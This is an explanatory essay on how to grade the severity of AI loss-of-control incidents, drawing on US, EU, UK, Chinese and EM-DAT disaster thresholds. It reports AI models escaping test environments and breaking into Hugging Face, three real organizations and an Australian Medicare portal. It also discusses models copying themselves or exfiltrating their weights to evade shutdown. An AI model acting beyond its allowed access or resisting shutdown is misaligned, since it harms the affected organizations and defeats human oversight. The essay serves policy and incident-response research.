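# Severity thresholds for AI loss of control incidents, and what disaster classification can offer them

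## What is an AI loss of control incident, and what is a severity grade for?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for their skill at exploiting vulnerable software had broken out of the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that the immediate consequences were limited, and that observers called the incident the first real case of loss of control, which researchers had long worried about.

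An AI loss of control incident is an event in which people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. A severity grade is a label for how serious such an event is, usually a number or a word on an ordered scale. Governments and safety regulators have graded storms, epidemics and nuclear accidents this way for decades. AI has no agreed scale, and some of the people drafting one have borrowed thresholds from disaster management, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. Whether those thresholds can work for AI depends partly on what counts as a loss of control and partly on what the grade is for.

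### Two definitions of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control in the AI literature and found no consensus. Definitions from older industries helped little. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, while in the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a mislaid radioactive source. The researchers focused on two definitions that had come out of large consultations.

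One definition is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists loss of control among four systemic risks and describes it as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Under this wording, losing any one of the three abilities is enough, and the loss doesn't have to be permanent or even long-lasting.

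The other is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, published in February 2026. The Safety Report defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It treats such scenarios as hypothetical and separates them from present-day cases of AI behaving in ways nobody intended. It also sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control erodes.

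The two definitions give different results for three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, all by its Claude models. A testing partner had set Claude a hacking exercise in which it had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic later explained that a configuration mistake had given the models access, and Claude got into the live systems of three real organizations. Anthropic discovered this afterwards, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The people running the test could not reliably direct the model, which was doing things they neither wanted nor knew about, so the events look like a loss of control under the Code's wording. They do not count as one under the Safety Report's wording, because the runs ended before anyone had to regain control.

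The Code's wording concerns what people were able to do, regardless of who was at fault. One can still quibble with the first of those verdicts, because Claude was attacking what it had instructions to attack, and the people who set up the environment had made the mistake.

The Code's definition is more useful for grading. Under the Safety Report's definition, only events near the top of any severity scale qualify, and the Safety Report identified no real event that qualified. Nobody can test a scale without cases at the bottom. It makes more sense to count an event as a loss of control whether or not control is easy to regain, and then grade how hard it is to regain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers the Safety Report's wording, but he is planning only for catastrophes, where a narrow definition is an advantage.

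A definition can also be too wide. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that, read literally, covers any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Many ordinary software faults would qualify. They also worry about people "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, which a scale that starts too low would encourage.

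Control is also relative to a person or a group. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that one group can have control of a situation while another has lost it, and that people can lose control by degrees to systems far below superintelligence. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were behind the attack. Anyone grading such an incident has to decide whether to assess the developer's control or the victim's.

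### The vocabulary of grading

An incident is an event that has happened, whether or not it did harm, while a risk is something that might happen. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. Definitions vary, which changes the counts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses among incidents, and notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classifies near misses as "hazards", along with risks that have not yet led to anything. In the Code, a near miss is a situation in which a *serious* incident could have occurred but did not, so an event can be both a minor incident and a near miss. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and moves through a hospital's network without changing anything, some incident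 counts may include the event while others leave it out.

Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the event from causing further harm once it has begun. Stix and colleagues use these two axes to define three degrees of loss of control, from Deviation through Bounded to Strict. Persistence differs from duration. A misbehaving program that anyone could switch off has almost no persistence, even if nobody notices it for three months. A program that copies itself across thousands of machines while engineers spend two days trying to stop it is highly persistent.

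Containment is the point at which an event can no longer spread, even if nobody has repaired the damage. Gruetzemacher distinguishes it from a later stage called threat neutralization. A contained system may still exist, perhaps as dormant copies on scattered devices, and responders who lift the restrictions too early have to contain it again. Under the Code, an incident is "resolved" once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. Anyone who records how long an incident lasted has to choose one of these end points, which could be weeks apart.

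A threshold is a value at which an event changes category, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money.

### When an incident becomes a disaster

Disaster management puts less weight on the size of an event than on whether the people affected can cope. The UN's 2009 definition of a disaster required losses to exceed what the affected community or society could handle with its own resources. On that view, the same flood can be a disaster in a poor district but not in a rich city.

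The current wording, which the UN General Assembly adopted in February 2017, is looser. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the glossary of the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), defines a disaster as an event of any size that seriously disrupts how a community or society functions. It arises when hazardous events meet conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity, and leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. The capacity to cope now appears only in an annotation, which says that a disaster "may test or exceed" that capacity and so may require outside help. The glossary still uses outside help to distinguish small disasters from large ones. A small-scale disaster affects only local communities, which need help from beyond their own borders, while a large-scale disaster affects a society and requires national or international help.

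*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines three levels of severity. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious form of the other harms. An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that disrupts how a community or society functions and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources".

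That last phrase is close to the UN's annotation, where "may" describes what disasters are sometimes like. In the OECD's definition it has to serve as a criterion, and it is a weak one because nearly any serious event *may* test somebody's capacity to cope. "Test" is also a lower threshold than "exceed", the 2009 wording. The OECD's version also leaves out the need for outside help, and with it the distinction between small-scale and large-scale disasters. That distinction is useful because an official can look up who had to send help.

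The only number in either text is the single death that makes an AI incident serious. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, which makes the ladder easier for governments to accept but harder to use for comparing countries. A larger problem for loss of control is that the ladder's levels depend only on harm, not on persistence. A model that had copied itself to servers around the world and that nobody could stop would be at most a "serious AI hazard" if it had so far hurt no one and damaged nothing.

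### Three jobs for a grade

A severity grade can trigger a response. Gruetzemacher proposes three severity classes, each with its own measures. In Class 0, responders step up monitoring, isolate particular systems or rely on automatic kill switches. In Class 1, they may segment or shut down networks and deny the AI system computing power. In Class 2, when a system is deliberately working against human control, they may go as far as shutting down power and industrial production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse.

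A grade can also trigger a report. Under the Code, a developer has two days to notify the authorities if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion about the cause is enough. The order makes more sense as a ranking of urgency than of harm, since a death comes third. Infrastructure disruptions and security breaches presumably come first because a failing grid or an escaped model can do more damage if nobody steps in.

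*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. Officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose the hack, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). A rule like the Code's would have narrowed the dispute to when OpenAI learned of the breach and whether it was serious.

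The remaining use of a severity grade is to make incidents countable and comparable, so that people can tell whether loss of control is becoming more common or more severe, and whether one country has more of it than another. Perset and Aranda wrote their definitions for this purpose, to inform a common reporting framework and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Counting requires everyone to apply the same threshold to the same kind of evidence every year, or the total may rise only because the rule changed.

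It is hard to find one threshold that suits all of these uses. A threshold of one death works fairly well for counting incidents, because deaths leave records, though tying a death to an AI system may be difficult. It is useless for response, because responders need to cut a runaway system off from the network before anyone dies. If the threshold were instead a system that keeps running after an operator sends a shutdown command, responders could act within minutes. That threshold would be much less useful for statistics, because whether an event crossed it would depend on whether somebody happened to try the command.

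Mistakes also differ greatly in how much harm they do. A needless report means some paperwork and perhaps some embarrassment for a company, while a needless Class 2 response could kill people. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure would affect life support equipment. The threshold for reporting can therefore be low and based on suspicion, but drastic action needs much better evidence, which may arrive too late.

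A single scale with several thresholds solves part of the problem, since a low grade can trigger a report and a high one a shutdown. But responders grade during the event and statisticians grade afterwards, so the same incident may deserve one grade on the first night and another in the annual figures. Officials also have a reason to grade low if a high grade obliges the government to shut down a network and they doubt the shutdown is worth it. The statistics would then understate the incident's severity.

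In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organization RAND in July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and governments lacked a common framework for analyzing such events. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments establish a shared definition with criteria for detection and consider mandatory reporting, and that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them. Gruetzemacher's classes have since given responders a set of measures to choose from, but only for catastrophic events in which regaining control is at least extremely costly. An incident with limited consequences, like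 the one at Hugging Face, seems to fall outside his scheme.

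## How do governments decide that an emergency is a national one?

Central governments mostly either ask whether local authorities can cope with an emergency or compare its deaths or cost with a fixed figure. The United States uses the first test but attaches a number to it, currently about two dollars per resident. That number is more arbitrary than it looks, and the president can ignore it.

### The American procedure

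A disaster declaration is a formal decision by a government that releases powers, money or outside help. *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* (2020), a rule change proposed by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), summarizes the legal test. Under the Stafford Act of 1988, the president may declare a major disaster after finding that an event is "beyond the capabilities" of the state and its local governments and that they need federal help. The test therefore depends on the state's capacity to respond as well as on the severity of the event.

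*Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps for members of Congress. Local and state officials first estimate the damage themselves. A governor who doubts that the state can manage alone may ask FEMA to join a preliminary damage assessment, which can take weeks. The officials estimate repair costs and insurance cover, and record casualties, displaced people and interrupted services. The governor then sends a request, generally within 30 days of the event, and must show that the state has activated its own emergency plan. FEMA advises the president whether to approve the request, but the president alone decides.

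FEMA reviews governors' requests under a federal regulation, *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration* (44 CFR 206.48). For Public Assistance, the program that pays for clearing debris, emergency work and rebuilding public and nonprofit facilities, the main factor is the estimated cost of the assistance per resident of the state. FEMA also looks for extreme damage in particular counties or tribal areas, and subtracts whatever insurance covers or should have covered. It considers whether the state has had other disasters in the past twelve months, and whether another federal program would suit the need better. It can also give a state credit for mitigation, such as a building code that the state can show reduced the damage, even when the cost per resident falls short of the usual figure.

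These rules are reasonable for distributing aid, but they are an odd measure of how serious an event was. Two identical floods in different states can lead to different decisions because one state had already had other disasters that spring or had insured its bridges.

For aid to households, FEMA uses a different calculation. It divides the estimated cost of the aid, in dollars, by the state's total taxable resources, in millions of dollars. Stienstra and colleagues apply this to the storms and floods in Wisconsin in August 2025, which called for about $33.1 million of household aid. Wisconsin had taxable resources of $461.1 billion, so its ratio was 71.9, and it got its declaration. Between 2008 and 2016, 85% of events with a ratio above 25 received this aid, compared with 45% of those between 10 and 25 and 10% of those below 10. The ratio measures capacity better than dollars per resident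 because it reflects how much a state could raise in taxes. FEMA also presents it as odds of success, which is more honest than a pass mark when somebody else makes the decision. Those odds have changed over time, however, with higher approval rates in every band between 2020 and 2023.

Assessing damage for weeks is too slow in a fast-moving crisis, so the American system has quicker routes. An emergency declaration, which can pay for immediate protective work, does not require a preliminary damage assessment. For wildfires, a governor can request a Fire Management Assistance Grant when a fire is burning out of control and threatens to become a major disaster. The president has delegated the decision on these requests to FEMA's regional administrators. The grant does not require a damage total because its purpose is to limit the damage. Of everything in the American system, it is probably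 the closest match for an AI that has escaped control but has not yet hurt anyone.

### What two dollars per resident buys

FEMA uses a figure for damage per resident, called the per capita indicator, to judge whether a state needs federal help. It multiplies this figure by the state's population at the last census. If the estimated cost of Public Assistance is higher than the result, FEMA takes this as a sign that the state may need help.

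The indicator was $1.94 in the 2026 fiscal year. PRIA's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), a page on a site that summarizes federal notices, lists a Federal Register notice that raises it to $2.01 from October 1, 2026, in line with inflation of 3.4%. The table applies the indicator to a state of 10 million people and to one of 600,000, slightly more than Wyoming's population. The last row uses a higher figure that a presidential council proposed in 2026.

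| Indicator | State of 600,000 | State of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1.94 (2026 fiscal year) | $1.16 million | $19.4 million |
| $2.01 (from October 2026) | $1.21 million | $20.1 million |
| $2.99 (proposed) | $1.79 million | $29.9 million |

A storm that does $5 million of damage to public property is therefore at four times the threshold in the small state and a quarter of it in the large one. In Delaware, after a severe winter storm in February 2026, FEMA's assessment found about $4.04 million of eligible costs among 989,948 residents, or $4.08 per resident, more than twice the indicator. In a state of 10 million, the same costs would have been 40 cents per resident.

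FEMA also applies a county indicator, which was $4.86 per resident at the time. Delaware's Sussex County had costs of $10.58 per resident and Kent County $6.54, while New Castle County, where most of the state's population lives, had only $0.50. The president declared a major disaster on May 29, 2026, and made Public Assistance available in Sussex and Kent. The local check matters because a statewide average can obscure severe local damage. The regulation mentions cases in which damage reached tens or even hundreds of dollars per resident locally while the statewide figure stayed low.

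Since 1999, FEMA has also required at least $1 million of damage, on the theory that even the least populous state could cover that much. It has never raised this minimum. When the indicator was $1 per person, the minimum was the effective threshold for any state with fewer than a million people. Inflation adjustments have since raised the indicator to $2.01, so the minimum now matters only for populations below about 498,000. No state is that small, which leaves only the territories affected.

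At a much higher threshold, FEMA can recommend raising the federal share of the costs from 75% to as much as 90%. PRIA's summary puts this threshold at $189 per resident for disasters declared in 2026, which comes to $113 million in the state of 600,000 and $1.89 billion in the state of 10 million. The American system thus has something like two grades of disaster, and the threshold for the second is almost a hundred times that for the first.

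### Where the dollar came from

FEMA began using the indicator informally in 1986 and set it at $1 per resident. It judged this to be a reasonable share of average personal income, using 1983 figures, and the amount also equaled about 0.1% of states' general fund spending. FEMA did not change the figure until 1999, by which time prices had risen by 51%. It has adjusted the indicator for inflation every year since, but it has never corrected for the inflation of those 13 years.

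In its 2020 proposal, FEMA described costs above the indicator as a strong sign that a state is "overwhelmed". This is hard to believe, because the indicator was originally about a thousandth of a state's general fund spending. FEMA largely acknowledged this in the same document, warning that it might be recommending declarations for events a state could easily afford. It proposed to raise the indicator to account for inflation it had missed, and to adjust it for each state's taxable resources.

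According to the Congressional Research Service's *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?* (2025), the policy would likely have raised the indicators by between 2% and 149%, depending on the state. Had it been in place from 2008 to 2017, there would likely have been 27% fewer major disaster declarations with Public Assistance. Critics objected that the plan put some communities at a disadvantage and that states already handled most incidents without federal help. After similar objections, FEMA had earlier dropped the idea of a "disaster deductible" that states would have had to meet before receiving money for permanent rebuilding.

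The Trump administration has twice reconsidered the state indicator. In April 2025 Cameron Hamilton, then FEMA's acting head, drafted a memo that proposed raising it by 400%. FEMA posted damage estimates for 76 of the disasters declared in 2024 that involved a request for Public Assistance, and 53 of those would have fallen short of the new figure. In May 2026 the FEMA Review Council, which President Trump set up to examine the agency, recommended a smaller increase, from $1.94 to $2.99. According to the American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change*, this would adjust the indicator for inflation between 1986 and 1999. The council calculated that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would not have met the higher figure. Those disasters averaged about 16 declarations and $113 million in federal spending a year, or roughly $7 million each.

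The administration could change the criteria for a declaration without Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026), although many of the council's other proposals would probably require legislation. The October 2026 increase to $2.01 covered only the past year's inflation, but policy is moving toward the council's position. Later that month, FEMA's chief told state officials that they must build up their reserves and handle most disasters without federal help, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026).

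The same run of storms and floods would have produced 27%, 29% or 70% fewer qualifying disasters, depending on the proposal and the years examined. Supporters of a higher indicator argue that federal money discourages states from preparing and buying insurance. Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) quotes Dominik Lett of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, making this case. It also reports the opposing case, that many state emergency officials lack the money and staff to take over, and that local storms below the threshold have devastated rural communities. Better measurement of the storms would not settle this argument, because it is about who should pay.

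Raising the indicator removes many small events from the list but leaves most of the spending unchanged. In the 2024 fiscal year, FEMA reported obligating about $33 billion for catastrophic disasters and $5 billion for all the others. If the harm from AI incidents is as unevenly distributed as the harm from storms, the number of incidents that count on an AI scale will also depend heavily on where its designers set the lowest threshold.

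The council also recommends basing payments to states on the physical conditions of a disaster, such as the category of a hurricane, the magnitude of an earthquake or the amount of rain, instead of an estimate of the damage. Insurers call this a parametric trigger. Its advantage is speed, because a wind speed is available the same day. But the payment may not match the damage, because a moderate storm can ruin a place with weak buildings and a violent one can pass over empty land. In E&E News' *Internal report urges Trump to transform disaster aid*, an outside expert named Kousky said of an earlier draft, "You could have too much or too little going out the door." Michael Méndez, a former adviser to FEMA, warned that poor and rural areas could suffer most, because they have had less investment in infrastructure.

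### What presidents do with the number

FEMA's recommendation does not bind the president, but for many years this seemed to make little difference. Of the 589 major disasters that presidents declared between 2005 and 2014, 494 had exceeded the state indicator. Presidents approved the other 95 even though they had not exceeded it, and FEMA's other factors may explain many of those cases.

Political scientists have nevertheless found that politics affects who gets a declaration. Reeves, in *Political Disaster*, found that from 1981 to 2004 a highly competitive state could expect twice as many declarations as an uncompetitive one. Schneider and Kunze (2023), as summarized in *Make it Burn* (2024), found no bias after very strong or very weak hurricanes, but after medium-strength ones, areas governed by the president's party received up to twice as many declarations. This makes sense, since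 nobody can plausibly deny aid after a catastrophic hurricane or demand it after a weak one. That leaves discretion over the cases in between, which is also where a threshold has to be set.

The disparity has become much easier to see since 2025. MPR News' *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid and denying Democratic states* (2026) reports an Associated Press analysis of requests since 1989. In his second term, Trump had approved 80% of requests from Republican governors and about 60% from Democratic ones, and more than three-quarters of requests from states that voted for him in 2024 but less than half from states that did not. In Barack Obama's second term, the approval rate was the same for states that had voted for and against him. A White House spokesperson denied any politicization and said that Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than his predecessors did. In his first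 term, Trump approved a greater share of requests from states that had opposed him, and Delaware, which got its declaration in May 2026, voted against him in 2024.

Thoroughness doesn't explain why Trump denied requests that FEMA's own figures supported. Politico counted nine requests for Public Assistance that he had denied since April 2025 even though the damage met the state indicator, according to a document from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (June 2026). Before April 2025, every such request since 2007 had eventually been approved. The council's plan would not prevent such denials. The law firm Baker Donelson points out in *FEMA Review Council's Final Report Fuels Legislative Momentum for the FEMA Act* that neither the council nor the main reform bill in Congress proposes to limit the president's discretion.

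Decisions have also become slower. Trump has taken an average of a month and a half to approve a request in his second term, compared with about three weeks in his first and under two weeks for the presidents from George H.W. Bush to Obama.

The number of declarations can change because the White House has changed its habits, even if the weather and the written threshold have stayed the same. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts declarations. It can also affect the figures in international disaster databases, which have used declarations of emergency as one ground for listing an event. But FEMA publishes its damage assessments, which is how journalists could tell that the president had turned down requests that met the threshold. An AI scale would need the same separation between assessment and decision. If an evaluator publishes the grade and a minister decides separately how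 to respond, outsiders can at least see when the response doesn't match the grade.

### Britain, the European Union and China

The UK has no equivalent of the per capita indicator. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, and disruption to communications, health services, or supplies of money, food or energy. Ministers and local responders do not have to wait for harm to occur, because the definition covers threatened damage.

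Central government sorts emergencies into levels according to who has to run the response. Local services handle most emergencies alone. In a "significant" emergency (level 1), a single government department usually leads the national support. A "serious" emergency (level 2) needs sustained coordination between several departments, normally through the crisis committee known as COBR. A "catastrophic" emergency (level 3) needs immediate direction from the center of government. The levels depend on whether an emergency exceeds the capacity of those who would otherwise handle it, but they have no numerical thresholds. This makes them vague about the size of an event, though it is fairly easy to establish afterward which level the government used, partly by checking whether COBR met.

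Britain's numbers are in a separate document, the National Risk Register, which covers emergencies the government plans for. Officials rate a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk on a five-point scale of impact (minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic). The bands for deaths have been 1 to 8, 9 to 40, 41 to 200, 201 to 1,000 and more than 1,000, so each upper limit is five times the one before. The bands for economic cost rise tenfold each time, from millions of pounds to tens of billions. Widening bands suit rough estimates, since an official who is wrong by a factor of two will usually be within one point of the right answer. However, the ratings are for possible emergencies, and a minister does not have to consult the register before declaring an actual one.

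The EU Solidarity Fund, which helps member states and candidate countries pay for recovery, combines both tests in its founding regulation. A natural disaster is "major" if direct damage in a country exceeds €3 billion in 2011 prices or 0.6% of the country's gross national income. The percentage is the lower threshold for countries with a national income below €500 billion. A country with an income of €20 billion, for example, qualifies when damage exceeds €120 million. The fund also covers regional disasters, generally when the damage exceeds 1.5% of the region's gross domestic product.

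Two features of the EU design are useful for AI. First, a country below the threshold can still get help if the same disaster was a major one in a neighboring eligible country, so a disaster that crosses a border can be treated as one event. Second, when the EU extended the fund to public health emergencies in 2020, it measured severity by public spending on the response instead of direct damage, because epidemics don't destroy buildings. It set the threshold at €1.5 billion in 2011 prices or 0.3% of national income. As with an epidemic, most of the cost of an AI incident may well be in the response.

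China grades workplace and industrial accidents by absolute size alone. The State Council's 2007 regulation on reporting and investigating them has four grades, and an accident gets the most severe grade it reaches on any of three measures.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million yuan |
| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million yuan |
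| Serious | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million yuan |
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more |

An accident's grade determines which level of government investigates it. County governments investigate ordinary accidents, cities and provinces investigate the next two grades, and the State Council or a department it authorizes investigates the especially serious ones. An accident becomes a national matter at the thirtieth death, whether it happens in Shanghai or in a poor rural county. Any scale based on death counts also needs a rule for late deaths. The regulation requires officials to report changes in the toll for 30 days after most accidents, or seven days after road accidents and fires.

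This is the easiest of these designs to apply consistently, but the regulation has no mechanism for adjusting the yuan figures, so inflation gradually pushes ordinary accidents into higher grades, just as it reduced the real value of FEMA's fixed floor of $1 million. The thresholds for deaths and financial losses are also hard to reconcile. Thirty deaths put an accident in the same grade as a loss of 100 million yuan, or about 3.3 million yuan per death, while ten deaths put it in the same grade as a loss of 50 million, or 5 million per death. Local officials also have a strong incentive to underreport deaths, since a count of 30 brings investigators from Beijing and a count of 29 does not.

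### An event with no single location

All of these rules were easier to write because a flood happens in a particular place. An AI system that escapes control may run on rented servers in several countries and do a little damage in each of many places.

The Stafford Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, regardless of cause, a fire, flood or explosion. An incident in which an AI model emptied a state's bank accounts would not obviously qualify, although one in which it blew up a refinery would. The Act's definition of an emergency is much broader and covers any occasion on which the president finds that federal help is needed to save lives, protect property or avert the threat of a catastrophe. Presidents can also interpret "major disaster" broadly, as Trump did in 2020 when he declared the COVID-19 pandemic a major disaster in every state.

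Because major disasters are declared by territory, the pandemic produced more than fifty declarations. Anyone using declarations to count disasters would have to merge them. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with storms. Stienstra and colleagues note that a search of FEMA's records for Florida hurricanes in 2024 returns two major disaster declarations for Hurricane Milton.

Averaging costs per resident creates the opposite problem, because it can hide a large incident that is spread across many states. Suppose an AI agent spreads through the computer systems of city governments across the US, and the cities spend $300 million on recovery, in proportion to their populations. Even if FEMA accepted every dollar as an eligible cost, that would be about 90 cents per resident, and no state would reach the indicator. Evenly spread costs would have to total about $666 million for every state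 to reach it. If the agent had instead done $1.3 million of damage in a single state of 600,000 people, that state would have reached it. Public Assistance also excludes most losses of private companies, which may be the main victims.

A test of absolute size avoids the averaging, but it needs a rule for which losses to add together. If an AI system's errors killed two people in each of 20 countries, each country would have an "ordinary" accident by China's figures, but the 40 deaths together would make an "especially serious" one. To reach that total, somebody has to collect the deaths from all 20 countries, establish that the same system caused them, and treat them as a single event. With a flood, it is mostly clear from the extent of the water which deaths belong together. With AI, the evaluators would have to decide whether two break-ins by copies of the same model, a week apart and on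 different users' accounts, are one event or two. They would also need a cut-off date for late losses, a common currency and a price year. The United States used fixed figures of this general kind to compare risks in its 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment.

The capacity test needs different information, starting with whose capacity is in question. Population and tax revenue are poor measures of the capacity to stop a system during a loss of control, because a small company with the password may be able to do so when a rich country cannot. A simpler approach, based on the British levels, is to record who had to step in. A developer may stop its own model unaided. In a worse case, it may need help from the companies that own the servers, then from a national government, and then from governments abroad. This measure doesn't depend on where the damage is, and most of these interventions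 can be traced through phone calls and official orders.

Such a test can also cover a self-copying model that nobody can stop, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. China's grades and the OECD's levels depend only on harm, so they would not cover it. FEMA's formula would include only the cost of the response.

The drawback is that a grade based on capacity depends partly on how well prepared the responders are. The same escape would get a low grade at a developer with a well-rehearsed team and a high grade at a careless one. This makes the grade useful for deciding who needs immediate help, but misleading as a measure of which company's models are more dangerous. A developer could also keep its grade down by refusing to ask for help. American governors rarely have a reason to do this because a disaster declaration brings their states money, whereas an AI company that asks for help may be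 investigated.

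## What counts as a disaster in the international databases?

Each government has its own test for an emergency, but researchers who compare disasters between countries need a common one. The most widely used international list is the Emergency Events Database, or EM-DAT. The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) has run it from the University of Louvain in Belgium since 1988, and it has more than 27,000 records going back to 1900. Its thresholds are simple enough to borrow for AI, but they only determine whether an event is listed and do not rank the listed events.

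### The entry criteria

An event has to meet only one of the conditions in EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*:

- at least ten people dead or missing
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless
- a call for international assistance or a declaration of emergency

None of the main criteria is a monetary threshold. CRED also has secondary criteria, which it uses mainly for older events without figures. An event can qualify, for example, as "the worst disaster in a country or region" or because it caused "considerable damage". According to EM-DAT's *FAQ*, at least two sources must confirm an event before CRED publishes it.

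These numbers put a broader definition into practice. EM-DAT's *Data Structure and Content Description* defines a disaster as an event that "overwhelms local capacity" and makes it necessary to request national or international help. This is a capacity test, much like the UN's 2009 definition. Ten deaths is a poor proxy for it, because most countries' emergency services can deal with a bus crash that kills ten people. In practice, EM-DAT is mostly a list of events that harmed a certain number of people. It has 2,937 records of road accidents between 1900 and 2024, more than for any other subtype of disaster, including river floods (2,678) and tropical cyclones (2,639).

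The harm also has to be unintended. EM-DAT covers natural hazards and technological disasters, but it limits the latter to "unintentional accidents", which excludes conflict, violence and terrorism. For example, it includes a plane crash caused by a faulty rudder but not one caused by a bomb.

### Who is affected?

EM-DAT defines the number affected as the "number of people requiring immediate assistance due to the disaster". The Asian Disaster Reduction Center's *Data Book 2020* uses a longer version, which refers to basic survival needs such as food, water and shelter. The total used for the threshold of 100 also includes the injured and people who need shelter because the disaster wrecked their homes. Someone who has lost money, data or electricity counts only if they need immediate help as a result.

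CRED usually takes the number of people affected from its sources, which do not share a definition of "affected". According to EM-DAT's *Human Impact Variables*, when a source gives only the number of damaged houses or affected families, the staff multiply it by five in developing countries and by three in industrialized ones. A flood that damages 20 houses in a developing country therefore qualifies for the database, while one in an industrialized country has to damage 34. If a source mentions "thousands" of people affected, the staff enter 2,000, which CRED admits is probably too low.

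These conventions are crude, but CRED publishes them, so users can see how a vague report became a number. AI incident records will need similar conventions, because reports of a break-in may mention "thousands of accounts" and someone will have to estimate how many people were affected.

### One criterion is enough

An event has to meet only one criterion, so a missing figure doesn't by itself exclude it. After a cyclone in a poor country, for example, an appeal for aid may come weeks before a reliable death toll.

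The drawback is that two records may have almost nothing in common. One may be for a storm that left 100 people needing blankets and somewhere to sleep, and another for an earthquake that killed tens of thousands, yet each counts as one disaster. If a country's total rises from 20 to 30, its disasters may have become more frequent, but they may also have become milder, and the total alone doesn't show whether they have.

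Some of the criteria also measure harm, such as deaths and lost homes, while others record government decisions, such as declarations. Radix's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, a critique on a website about disaster research, argues that declarations and appeals are mainly political. Leaders may avoid asking for help they need for fear of looking incompetent, or may ask for help in order to look decisive. The appeal criterion is also loose, since EM-DAT counts "any request for international assistance", according to *Factors associated with international humanitarian aid appeal for disasters*. Evidence from the United States supports Radix's critique, because presidents have become slower to declare disasters and more willing to refuse while the law has stayed the same.

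How much this distorts the database depends on the hazard, and it hardly matters for epidemics. *What makes an epidemic a disaster* (Tonnelier, Delforge and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,525 epidemics in EM-DAT up to 2023, of which only 52 involved a declaration of emergency and seven an appeal for aid. Almost all the rest must have qualified on the number of people harmed. The share with a declaration or appeal could well be higher for storms, because governments routinely ask for help after them.

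Users can partly get around the problem, because EM-DAT has separate columns for deaths, people affected, appeals and declarations. Anyone who distrusts declarations can keep only the events with at least ten deaths. Storing each measure separately is probably the most useful feature for an AI register to copy, because people who disagree about the threshold can still use the same data.

### A village of 90 people

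Radix also objects that the thresholds of ten deaths and 100 people affected are arbitrary, and that 11 and 99 would serve just as well. In its example, lightning kills nine people in a village of 90. The village has no power to declare a state of emergency, and it gets through with help from nearby. EM-DAT would not record the event, even though a tenth of the villagers died, and the village is too small to ever have 100 people affected. If the help had come from across an international border, the same lightning strike might have qualified through the call for assistance.

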